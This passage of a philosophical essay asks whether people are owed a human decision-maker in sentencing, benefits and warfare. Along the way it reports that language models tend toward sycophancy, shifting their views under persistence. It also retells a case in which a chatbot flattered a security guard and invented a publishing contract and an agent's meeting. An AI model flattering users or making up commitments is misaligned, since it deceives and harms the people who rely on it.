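In other pleas, a person accepts every fact in the file but asks the decision-maker to see those facts differently. Suppose a man who has been out of work for a year robs a bank with his own gun. He waves the gun to hurry a slow teller, and she dies of a heart attack. He did not know she was ill. The lawyers agree on these facts, but the defence will describe a desperate man who frightened someone, and the prosecutor an armed robber whose victim died. A language model can write either account fluently and weigh one against the other, but it may settle on whichever it was given last. Language models tend to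 agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy, so a model that changes its view after a plea may have done so more because it gave in to persistence, as tired officials also do, than because it gained an insight.

Someone may also ask for an exception. Suppose the programme ends support for anyone who misses a reassessment, and a woman misses hers because she is in intensive care. She accepts the facts and the rule, but says the people who wrote it cannot have meant it for cases like hers. Aristotle thought a judge should sometimes correct the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said about the case, and he called this equity.

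Members of the public used to think that computers could not do this. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They expected AI to apply rigid criteria well and to make moral judgments badly. The paper coined the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

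That was a fair description of earlier systems. A language model in 2026 can easily recognize that being in intensive care is a good excuse, but it may lack permission to act on it, as the Arkansas nurses did. The new difficulty is that a model may be too easy to negotiate with. A clerk's exception usually stays in one office, but if one applicant finds wording that works on a model, thousands can be using it within days, and the agency will then want the rigid rule back.

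### Mercy and its critics

A person who concedes the facts, the rule and its purpose can still ask for mercy, which Huq defines as an official's choice to soften a legal consequence that someone would otherwise lawfully face. Fuller similarly distinguishes a person who says "Give me that!", who may only be begging, from one who says "I have a right to it" and so appeals to a standard that others can test.

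Some philosophers distrust mercy. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant calls the right to pardon the most slippery of all a sovereign's rights. He would allow it only for wrongs against the sovereign, because letting off a man who has wronged a fellow subject does that subject a serious injustice. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian reformer, regarded pardons as a sign of bad legislation. He thought officials should not remit a necessary punishment and the law should not impose an unnecessary one. Their objections form a dilemma. Leniency given for a good reason is simply justice, since everyone in the same position should get it, and leniency given without a good reason is favouritism. Anyone who accepts this will count a machine's lack of mercy as an advantage.

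One reply is that a reason can permit leniency without requiring it. If any sentence from eight to ten years would be just, a judge who chooses eight out of compassion wrongs nobody. This reply covers only leniency within the just range, so it does not answer Kant about pardons. It also does not fully answer the complaint about fairness, because a defendant in another courtroom who did the same thing and got ten years may still ask why the sentences differ.

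Huq has a different objection. Mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to, so he thinks it a poor foundation for any right. But people can have a right to ask for something they have no right to receive. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon or a lighter sentence, though it does not promise them one. The condemned person asks after the court has passed sentence, however, and Huq observes that officials can sometimes show mercy even after an algorithm has decided. Mercy may therefore be a reason to keep a governor with the power to pardon, but it is a weaker reason to insist that a human being make the first decision.

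A machine can shorten a sentence, but that may not be mercy. If engineers program leniency for defendants with sick children, the next defendant with a sick child can claim it as his due, so it isn't mercy. Cutting one sentence in ten at random isn't mercy either. A language model can read a plea and settle on a lower sentence without a rule that requires it or a random draw. Whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy has to come from compassion, which a prisoner who only wants to go home early has no reason to care about. Whether a machine or a judge decides seems to matter more if mercy means giving up something one was entitled to insist on, because a machine has nothing to give up. But a judge who reduces a sentence gives up nothing of her own either, since the state is the one entitled to punish.

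### Experiments on hearings before machines

Psychologists have studied for decades why people accept decisions that go against them. Having a say helps, and can do so even when people expect little influence over the result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether this is also true when the judge is a machine.

Americans in two large online samples read a short story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. In the first experiment he was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, asking for bail on a marijuana charge, or being sentenced for the bank robbery described above. The second used only the bail story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke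 to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The last three rows give the average change in that rating.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Stories | Refund, bail, sentencing | Bail |
| Algorithm in place of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing in place of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
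| Reasoning that outsiders can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People thought the human judge was fairer, by a similar margin whether the case concerned a camera or a prison term. But they also thought a hearing was worthwhile in front of a machine, and the researchers found no reliable difference between its value there and its value in front of a person. In the second experiment, readers rated a machine that gave John a hearing and intelligible reasoning about as fair as a human judge who gave him neither. The hearing raised the ratings even though John lost in every version. This is some evidence that ordinary people share Fuller and Waldron's intuition.

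The researchers also asked readers how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good chance to speak. They estimated how much of the gap between human and machine each answer explained. Accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent, thoroughness for 27.3 percent, understanding for 12 percent, and having a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates rest on assumptions that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. If they are roughly right, most people who prefer a human judge do so mainly because they expect a more careful and accurate one, and a better machine might change their minds.

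There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to Dobbs. The readers judged a stranger's treatment from a few paragraphs, and nobody in the experiments had anything to lose or pleaded for anything. The data also come from 2020 and 2021, when few people had talked with a capable language model.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants in which a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Less comfortably, the review narrowed the gap even when the judge barely looked. NJB's seminar notice for the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes a version in which the judge's review was either thorough or brief. Demir,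 Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated AI judges lower than human ones on both procedure and how they treat people, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human presence makes a bad automated process look legitimate. Their result means that people can rate a process as fairer because a human is present, whether or not that human listened. A government could therefore get high ratings easily by putting a judge's name under the algorithm's answer.

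### Feeling heard without anyone hearing

The same can happen when no human is present. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, retells the story of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot answered him at length, praised his work and was available whenever he came back. Over some months it told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent in his town. No agent came, because the chatbot had made up the contract and the meeting. The man printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

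The guard had found an attentive listener, but the chatbot had no power to publish a poem, so nothing he said could have had the effect he believed it was having. Dobbs's assessor was similarly powerless, but she did not pretend otherwise. A benefits office could easily reproduce the guard's experience by having a patient, sympathetic model answer the telephone while a formula that the model cannot change sets the hours. Callers might well feel better afterwards. Chen and colleagues anticipated something like this in their 2022 paper, which warned that an agency could hold long hearings before a machine with no effect on the result.

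Research on hearings between people suggests that the comfort might not last, because people who discover that their participation was a sham get little satisfaction from it. But the deception is wrong whether or not they discover it. The guard would have been deceived just as badly if he had never learned the truth, although he would have been happier.

### Whether the listener has to be human

Huq argues that the interest in taking part cannot justify a right to a human decision. He looks first at American criminal law, which ought to protect that interest if any law does. Most defendants use their constitutional right to counsel to choose a lawyer to speak for them, so he reads the right as protecting the choice of a representative, not personal involvement. Those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules that few of them understand. This shows that participation need not be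 in person. It is weaker evidence about who should hear the case, because a lawyer still needs someone or something to address, and the right to counsel would be worth little if the judge did not listen.

His point about dignity is stronger. In welfare offices and busy criminal courts, the human decision-maker may size up the applicant in a few minutes, unlike the patient judge that defenders of hearings tend to picture. The applicant has to set out her failings in front of a powerful stranger who may dislike her. Huq thinks an impersonal machine could be easier on a person's self-respect. That is surely true for some applicants, such as a woman who would rather tell a machine that she can no longer wash herself. This is a reason to offer applicants the choice, but it does not show that someone who wants a human listener is confused.

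Huq doubts that such a wish deserves to be protected by a right. He thinks that once the demand for an explanation has been met, possibly by another machine, what remains is a raw need for human company that our children may not share, and that now looks like little more than "an aesthetic preference". But the possibility that people will stop wanting something is a weak reason to discount it while they still want it. Huq is right, though, that the wish alone does not give the state a duty.

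Two imaginary cases test the claim more directly. In the first, a woman appeals to an official who has already made up his mind. He lets her finish, thanks her and confirms the 32 hours. In the second, a woman tells a language model that her hands are much worse at night, which her file does not mention. The model, which has the authority to change the decision, rechecks the programme's rules, finds that night-time needs count, and raises her hours to 38. It does not change the figure for callers who merely cry or flatter it. By Fuller's standard, only the second woman took part in the decision. Anyone who thinks the first woman had the better hearing because a human being sat opposite her needs an argument other than participation.

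Defenders of human hearings can fall back on the claim that a human listener is necessary for a hearing but not sufficient. On this view, the closed-minded official fails to provide one, but so does the model, because it processed the woman's words but never took her point. This argument returns to the dispute about whether machines can act for reasons, and appealing to hearings adds nothing new to that dispute. It is also awkward to tell the woman with 38 hours that her plea had no hearing when she can see that it worked.

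The claim that a human should hear a plea for mercy is more plausible when the plea is refused. Suppose two women make the same plea, one to a fair official and the other to an equally fair model. The official and the model are both open to persuasion, but they reject the plea for the same good reason and explain why in the same words. The woman who spoke to the model may still say that nobody listened to her. She had as much influence as the other woman, so if she has a complaint, it must be that she missed something one person gives another by listening, even while saying no.

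## Being recognised as a person by the one who decides

Susienka has an account of what the refused woman missed. On this account, someone who faces prison, or whose insurer will not pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision will do to her, and a correct verdict does not show that she had one. The argument, which has five steps, is mainly about people who already have duties to the affected person, as judges have to defendants, doctors to patients and citizens to one another. An official in charge of Dobbs' home care seems close enough to these cases for the argument to apply.

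1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect, simply as a person and whatever their merits.
2. Some decisions reach the core of a person's life, such as their liberty or health. Respect then requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means judging that it is right for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for them, and owning that judgment.
3. Only a moral agent can do this.
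4. AI systems are not moral agents of the required kind.
5. So when an AI system makes such a decision, the affected person goes without the respect that others owe them, even if experts agree that the decision is right.

Susienka concludes that the loss is sometimes serious enough to justify a right to a human decision, and leaves the question of when to public debate.

The term "recognition respect" comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished it from appraisal respect, the esteem people earn by their character or skill. A judge may think little of a burglar and still owe him recognition respect, which for Darwall means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that the burglar is a person. Susienka argues that the judge must also face what the sentence will do to the burglar's life, which is hard emotionally as well as intellectually, and that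 a judge who is unmoved by this gives us reason to worry.

This complaint differs from the one about responsibility gaps, where something goes wrong and nobody can fairly take the blame. When a judge reads out a sentence that a machine worked out, everybody can see who the judge is and the sentence may be perfect, but the judge has only reported a conclusion. On this view, it doesn't help that an AI court would treat everyone alike, because it wouldn't recognise any of them as a person.

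Some offenders seem to care about being recognised as a person by whoever sentences them. In the lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that one might make more errors. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where expected accuracy seemed to explain much of the preference for human judges. But the participants in those experiments were judging a stranger's case, while Dhami's offenders had been through the system themselves. Dhami was describing people she had met, though, not reporting a survey, and she would herself choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks there is some truth in the offenders' view. On his view, punishing someone treats them as responsible for what they did, which is a form of respect we do not extend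 to small children or animals. That respect may be complete only if whoever sentences them can take responsibility too.

Susienka's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI systems are not the right kind of agent. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotion, a body like ours and the vulnerability that people share. In support, she quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that "ethics is personal in a way that science is not", because the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. This is plausible for advice, since parents may take a suggestion to stop treatment differently when it comes from a doctor who has lost a child. It is less plausible for a prison sentence, because courts use robes and written law to try to keep its force from depending on which judge imposes it.

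### Liable to be judged in turn

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a political account of what is missing when a machine decides. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the parties could always, in some meaningful sense, change places. They call this role-reversibility, and say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of burglary, for example, may one day be tried by other jurors. The juror therefore reaches the verdict with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict becomes a case of people governing themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not say that juries arose for this reason, but they count it among the best reasons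 to keep them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If its main benefit is that jurors convict with more care when they could be tried themselves, a machine that convicts with equal care gives defendants the same protection. The matched cases stipulate equal care, so this benefit cannot favour the human judge, and only the idea of self-rule remains. Even self-rule might survive in another form, because the voters and legislators who adopt a machine judge will themselves be subject to its judgments. This is a fair answer for criminal courts, where anyone may be tried, but a poor one for home care if the people who choose the formula do not expect it to decide their own care.

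The ideal of role-reversibility also raises a problem for human judges. An American immigration judge is a citizen, so he cannot be deported from the United States. A male judge who rules on how a prison treats its pregnant inmates will never be a pregnant inmate. If role-reversibility means that the judge could literally change places with the affected person, both judges fail. If it means only that the judge could end up in a comparable position, as a foreigner in another country or a sick man who depends on an official's decision, then what matters is that he can suffer and lose things. This is very close to the shared vulnerability in Susienka's argument.

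Shared vulnerability may explain both views. Being liable to judgment matters because judgment can hurt. Suppose the law allowed the state to try a robot judge for taking bribes and lock it up for five years. The robot would be liable to judgment, but confinement would not hurt it, and nobody would think that it stood on an equal footing with defendants.

This explanation is incomplete. A colonial magistrate could bleed and grieve like the people he sentenced, even if no local court could try him. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object to his position however kindly he behaved. Susienka's objection would depend on whether he saw the people before him as his equals. Both arguments involve vulnerability, but the first also makes demands on how a society distributes power, and the second on the attitude of the person deciding.

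Vulnerability might also matter because people learn from it. Someone who has been ill knows something about illness. But an assessor in good health may know little about living with stiff hands, and a language model has learned from many first-hand accounts, so it is not clear that the human assessor knows more.

Tasioulas makes a different claim, that a judge who shows mercy responds to a fellow human being whose troubles the judge might have shared. A machine could hand down the same lenient sentence, but it could not convey that response, because it has no part in the human condition. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, go further and say that role-reversibility facilitates mercy and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Brennan-Marquez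 made a milder claim in a lecture that February, that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. The milder claim is safer, since a machine can plainly deliver the leniency itself. The response it cannot convey matters most to someone whose plea has failed, because it is the only thing she could still have received.

### Killed by a machine

Lawyers and philosophers had already argued over much of this in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. According to Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, the South African lawyer was the first to bring formal international attention to the subject, in a 2013 report as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether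 such weapons can hit the right targets from the question of whether they should kill anyone even if they can. In the second question, the same missile kills a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill, and the only difference is whether a person or a computer chose him.

*Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015) points out that an enemy may kill a combatant at any time, so it is unclear whether he still has a right to life that an autonomous weapon could violate. The usual answer is that his dignity still gives him a right not to be killed in an arbitrary, unaccountable or inhumane way. Campaigners also have a tactical reason to appeal to dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* notes that the more common argument, that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, implies that using them on soldiers is acceptable, and that engineers might one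 day build weapons that can tell the difference.

Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to ones and zeros, an object to destroy. The victim also loses any chance, however slim, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber and qualified for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Soldiers first have to ask whether the law lets them fire and may then ask whether they want to, and an autonomous weapon removes the second question.

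Part of this argument is about outcomes, because some people live who would otherwise have died, and the rest is about hope. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance to plead, but he values a world in which nobody has ruled out the possibility.

The next argument shows something slightly different, that it can be wrong to settle someone's fate before the case arises. Heyns compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature decides in advance that everyone who fits a description must die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board. A human being gives the final order in both examples, so the objection is to deciding in advance, and it applies to both the Arkansas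 formula and the printed table. It applies less clearly to a language model that processes each file as it comes in, although the agency has agreed beforehand to accept its output.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that human beings have no authority to kill without applying their minds, and so have no such authority to give a machine. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports his further argument that anyone about to lose their life deserves a valid reason, and that a calculation cannot replace human review.

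An obvious reply is that an artillery shell does not recognise its victim either. Saxon observes that people have killed one another for millennia without giving reasons, and that the laws of war do not ask soldiers to give any. Civilians who die in a lawful attack on a military target are unlikely to learn why. He quotes Frances FitzGerald's description of the bombing of Vietnam, in which an unseen pilot left only debris and bodies. He also cites the Yugoslavia tribunal, which held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, because that offence concerns humiliation and degradation. Saxon cares about how and why we are treated as we are, not about who or what treats us that way.

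But not all the cases Saxon collects help him. The International Criminal Court has treated burying corpses in latrine pits as an outrage upon dignity. The dead feel nothing, so it seems an act can be degrading because of what it expresses, and a killing by machine might be degrading in the same way. Saxon can fairly answer that none of these cases depended on whether a person or a machine had acted.

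Heyns accepts that the missile is the same whether a human or a machine decides to launch it. But he thinks that knowing a machine might decide to kill them affects everyone's dignity in advance. He notes that how people die already matters in law, which forbids some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it permits the death penalty. The comparison is weak because stoning is a different and crueller death, whereas the missile causes the same death in both cases.

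In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow takes up the comparison with a missile and argues that respect for an enemy's humanity requires some relationship between the one who kills and the one who dies. If the robot itself does the killing, there is no such relationship. But if the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, it resembles a missile, and whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention. Conventions can change, so an objection based on them is less permanent than campaigners would like. It is still an objection while the convention lasts, as people's reactions to a desecrated grave illustrate.

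Heyns would allow weapons under "meaningful human control", which he thinks might exist where people only program the weapon and keep a real power to override it. A soldier could meet that standard without thinking about the target, so it does not ensure that anyone bears the moral weight of the death.

The reply about shells has less force against Susienka, because a doctor has a prior duty to look after a patient and usually has time to think, whereas an artillery officer has no such duty to the people under the shells.

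### The indifferent official, the panel and the agency

Suppose an official with sixty files to clear before the weekend reads the first woman's papers correctly, gives her the right 32 hours and feels nothing about it. By Darwall's standard he may have respected her, since he treated her claim as one that counted. By Susienka's standard he did not bear the weight, and she is no better off than the woman whose case the machine decided. That is a problem for anyone who bases a right to a human decision on recognition, because on this standard a human decided and still did not recognise her. It would be worse if the official despised her, which a machine cannot do. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and would let them have one.

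A defender can say that the official at least could have recognised her and failed in a duty to do so, whereas the machine had no such duty. But a right to someone who could have cared is much weaker than a right to someone who does, though it may be all that a state can promise. No official can agonise over sixty files a day, and a cancer doctor who felt every refusal fully would not last long in the job. It is more reasonable to demand that the decision-maker attend to the person's situation and be ready to be moved when the case calls for it.

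The woman cannot tell from her letter which kind of official she had. The difference is still real, just as the security guard's deception would still have been harmful if it had gone undiscovered. But it is hard to design a right around this difference, because neither she nor a court could check whether the agency had complied.

Suppose three doctors on an insurer's panel read a patient's records and, without ever meeting him, vote against paying for a drug. Susienka says that the person who appreciates the stakes should both make the decision and communicate it. Taken literally, this would condemn the panel and also many appeal courts, which decide from documents alone, yet few people think that appeal judges insult the people whose cases they read. The greater danger with a panel is that each member assumes the others have thought hard about the patient. Susienka does warn about this,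 since recognition also fails when the weight of a decision is spread so thinly that nobody feels it. The insurer could reduce the danger by making one member write and sign the decision. Recognition therefore does not require face-to-face contact, though such contact may make it easier.

An agency could also use machines respectfully. It might consult disabled people about the rules, test the system on hundreds of old cases, and have a director who reads a sample of refusals every week and worries about some of them, before letting the system set everybody's hours. Tasioulas would say that the director's responsibility is distant and diffuse, unlike a judge's responsibility for a particular sentence. That is true, but the people affected could hardly complain that nobody at the agency took them seriously, only that nobody considered each of them individually.

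Whether they have a claim to that seems to depend on the kind of decision, not just on how much is at stake. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates from a glass container to decide the order in which it would call up young men for Vietnam. Lives depended on the draw, and nobody considered any of the men individually. Many people hated the draft, but losing a lottery is not an insult, because the draw involves no judgment of the people who lose. A judge who sentences someone for a crime blames that person for a particular act, and it is much easier to see why blame should come from someone who can mean it. The decision about Dobbs' hours lies somewhere between the two, since nobody blames her for anything but somebody has to judge what her needs amount to. Susienka's second premise therefore looks strongest for punishment and weaker for benefits.

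### A machine that could bear the weight

A language model in 2026 can write that it understands how hard the news must be. Susienka worries that people will mistake such sentences for recognition, given how readily they form attachments to chatbots. If a later system had a moral life, with things it could lose and an understanding of what a refusal does to someone, the main argument would not apply to it, because that argument assumes that AI systems are not moral agents.

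Susienka also argues that even if such a system could bear the weight of the decision, it would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another, so we would still have to ask whether we ought to hand the decision over. This argument is weaker than it looks, because many of the duties it relies on come from roles, which people acquire by taking a job. A doctor newly arrived from abroad has duties to her patients as soon as she starts work. It is not clear why a moral agent of another kind could not acquire such duties by appointment too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have a firmer answer, because they would also ask whether the system could stand trial under the same law, and whether it would lose anything if convicted.

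Building a system that truly bore the weight of its decisions would create a new problem. If bearing that weight is a burden, a system that issued ten thousand refusals a day would carry far more of it than we would ask of any official.

### What happens to those who stop deciding

Susienka also argues that handing grave decisions to machines degrades the people who used to make them, an argument that does not depend on what machines lack. Susienka takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that democracy needs citizens with a sense of "effective responsibility", who help to form the values they live by. A judge who has to apply a law to the person in front of her must keep facing the question of whether the law is good. Susienka's examples include jurors who acquit against the law and people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped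 from slavery. A machine that applied the act accurately would have sent all of those people back without any judge having to see them.

Human involvement keeps moral questions open, but people can answer them badly. People have also used the freedom to depart from the law for unjust ends. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit the men who had killed Emmett Till, a fourteen-year-old Black boy.

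Saxon rejects the claim that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the dead, but makes a similar argument about the living. Fighting at machine speed leaves commanders no time to reflect on what they are doing, and he expects their judgment to deteriorate as a result. He thinks people cannot properly hand over to software their responsibility to think about such grave matters.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, distinguish intrinsic dignity, the worth that every human being has, from social dignity, the standing that comes with a role. Technology does not change intrinsic dignity, although people can fail to honour it, but social dignity can fall. Judges have standing because they weigh evidence and give reasons, and they may lose some of it if they let a system do the thinking or cannot explain its advice. Tamez and Symons recommend training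 for judges and systems that support reason-giving. They also accept that it is sometimes good for an office to lose dignity, so judges' loss of standing does not by itself wrong anybody who comes before them.

How far people lose their judgment when they stop using it is an empirical question, and the loss would not be unique to AI, since a judge bound by mandatory sentences also gets little practice. Even if the loss is large, it falls on officials and society, and it is not the role of Dobbs, who applied for home care, to keep officials in moral training. Because the harm builds up as AI makes more decisions, it fits better with a form of the right that Tasioulas suggests, a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for human beings, with some freedom to choose which. That right would give Dobbs a reason, as a citizen, to want people to keep making many such decisions,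 but it would not entitle her to have a person decide her own case.

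## Holding someone to account for a decision

The assessor who told Tammy Dobbs about her 32 hours could neither explain the number nor change it. Tasioulas says that when a machine takes over, one thing people lose is an official who answers for the decision. This seems a more practical loss than losing recognition, but people mean several things by accountability.

Someone is answerable for a decision if the affected person can ask them to justify it and is owed a reply. Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong, and it is fair only if they knew or should have known what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or face a penalty. The power to correct is the authority to change the decision. None of the four applied to the assessor, but they might all have applied to someone else in Arkansas.

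### Which kinds need a human decider

An organization can be legally liable for a decision that no individual person made. Courts make employers pay for what their employees do at work, and an agency can usually compensate people better than a nurse could. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced that Earnest, a student lender, would pay $2.5 million to settle claims about the AI models it used to assess applicants. She alleged that the models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, that Earnest had not tested them for this, and that the company gave some people inaccurate reasons for turning them down. No court ruled on these claims, but the settlement did not require anyone to find an employee who had refused a particular student.

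Correcting a decision requires someone with the authority to change it, though that person can step in after a machine has decided. Problems arise when nobody has that authority. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complains that reviewers of some automated assessments in Australia, even at the tribunal, can only order a new assessment, which the system then carries out. Courts also send cases back to the official who got them wrong, but an official can take the criticism into account, whereas a fixed formula given the same inputs will produce the same answer.

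Answerability is less straightforward, because a firm can owe someone an explanation of an assessment that no person made. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to have Dun & Bradstreet explain, in a way she could follow, how the assessment had actually used her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough.

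People often answer for decisions they did not make. A doctor who takes over a ward explains the treatment her predecessor started, and stops it if she cannot defend it. An official could do the same for the woman with the machine's letter by reading her file, then either defending the 32 hours as his own view or withdrawing them. To do this, he has to understand the case. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), a study of responsibility inside organisations, treats the skills and knowledge to question a system as a precondition for being responsible for its use. If an agency has one complaints officer for ten thousand letters, that officer cannot know the cases well enough to answer for them.

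Adensamer and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to others and may face consequences. A language model could reply to the woman faster than the official and perhaps more clearly, but it would face no consequences for a bad explanation. The agency could face them if it treats the model's replies as its own.

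Blame is the hardest of the four to transfer. A woman can resent an official who throws away her letter out of spite, but if a machine misreads the letter, there is no obvious person for her to resent.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer of a lawnmower, for example, is responsible if a blade comes loose, and the owner is responsible if he mows over someone's foot. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer cannot foresee what it will do, and neither can the owner, who did not program it and cannot follow its workings. If it then harms someone, neither of them had the knowledge or control that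 responsibility requires, so it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias thought that societies would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The officer who launched it did not choose the target, and the more autonomy the aircraft has, the less fair it is to blame him. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

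An obvious reply is that the person who chose to use the machine is responsible. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict when it will bite, but if he knows it is dangerous and lets it loose in a park, we blame him for the bite. An officer who launches a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender is in much the same position. He could foresee that something like this bombing might happen, even though he could not foresee this particular one.

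People who choose to use a machine can be blamed for its mistakes only if they took an unreasonable risk. Suppose an agency tests a language model on thousands of old cases, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than officials do, and keeps checking the model's decisions. The model then wrongly refuses one woman for a reason nobody can reconstruct. Nobody behaved badly, so nobody is to blame. The same can happen when humans decide. If a careful jury convicts an innocent man because an honest witness mistook him for someone else, nobody is to blame, and the most he can ask for is release, compensation and an apology.

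The responsibility gap is real but narrower than it first looked, and machines do not create it. They may make it more common, because they would replace some careless or spiteful human mistakes with mistakes that are nobody's fault. The woman would have no one to resent, but she would also not be treated spitefully. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices.

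Another reply is that organisations can take the blame themselves, as when people blame an airline, and not just its mechanics, for years of skipped maintenance. This runs into what theorists call the problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible but nobody can work out each member's share. Language models make the problem worse by involving more parties. One company trains the model, another adapts it for welfare offices, a department buys it and a manager writes its instructions, and each can blame the others. A law or contract that names one of them in advance would settle who must pay and who must explain, but not who deserves the blame, which depends on what each of them knew and did.

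### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also fill a gap in accountability by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the operator's disgrace protects the reputation of the system and of the company that built it.

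In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Such cases are hard partly because the human operator typically does share some of the blame. But other people had designed the system that failed to recognise a pedestrian, and had chosen to test it on a public road with one person watching.

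Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) explains why a human supervising an automated system often has little control over it. In the studies he cites, drivers need around ten seconds to take back basic control of a self-driving car, and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. He suggests that the driver is there to reassure the public and to provide someone to hold liable. He also discusses border police who get lists of suspicious passengers from an algorithm. In theory they can ignore a name on the list, but in practice they seem very unlikely to. An EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

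Something similar happens in office work. As Adensamer and colleagues point out, the staff who use a decision system usually had no say in buying it. Their managers expect them to decide faster with it, catch its mistakes and remain responsible for the results. A Nevada referee who signs a machine's draft ruling after five minutes would be easy to blame if the ruling was wrong.

An official's signature gives the affected person the name of someone to hold responsible, and the law may accept it as the human review that some statutes require. But if the official had no real control over the decision, the affected person has the wrong name, and the people who did have control become harder to reach. This is a problem for anyone who wants human deciders for the sake of accountability.

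### Australia's Robodebt scheme

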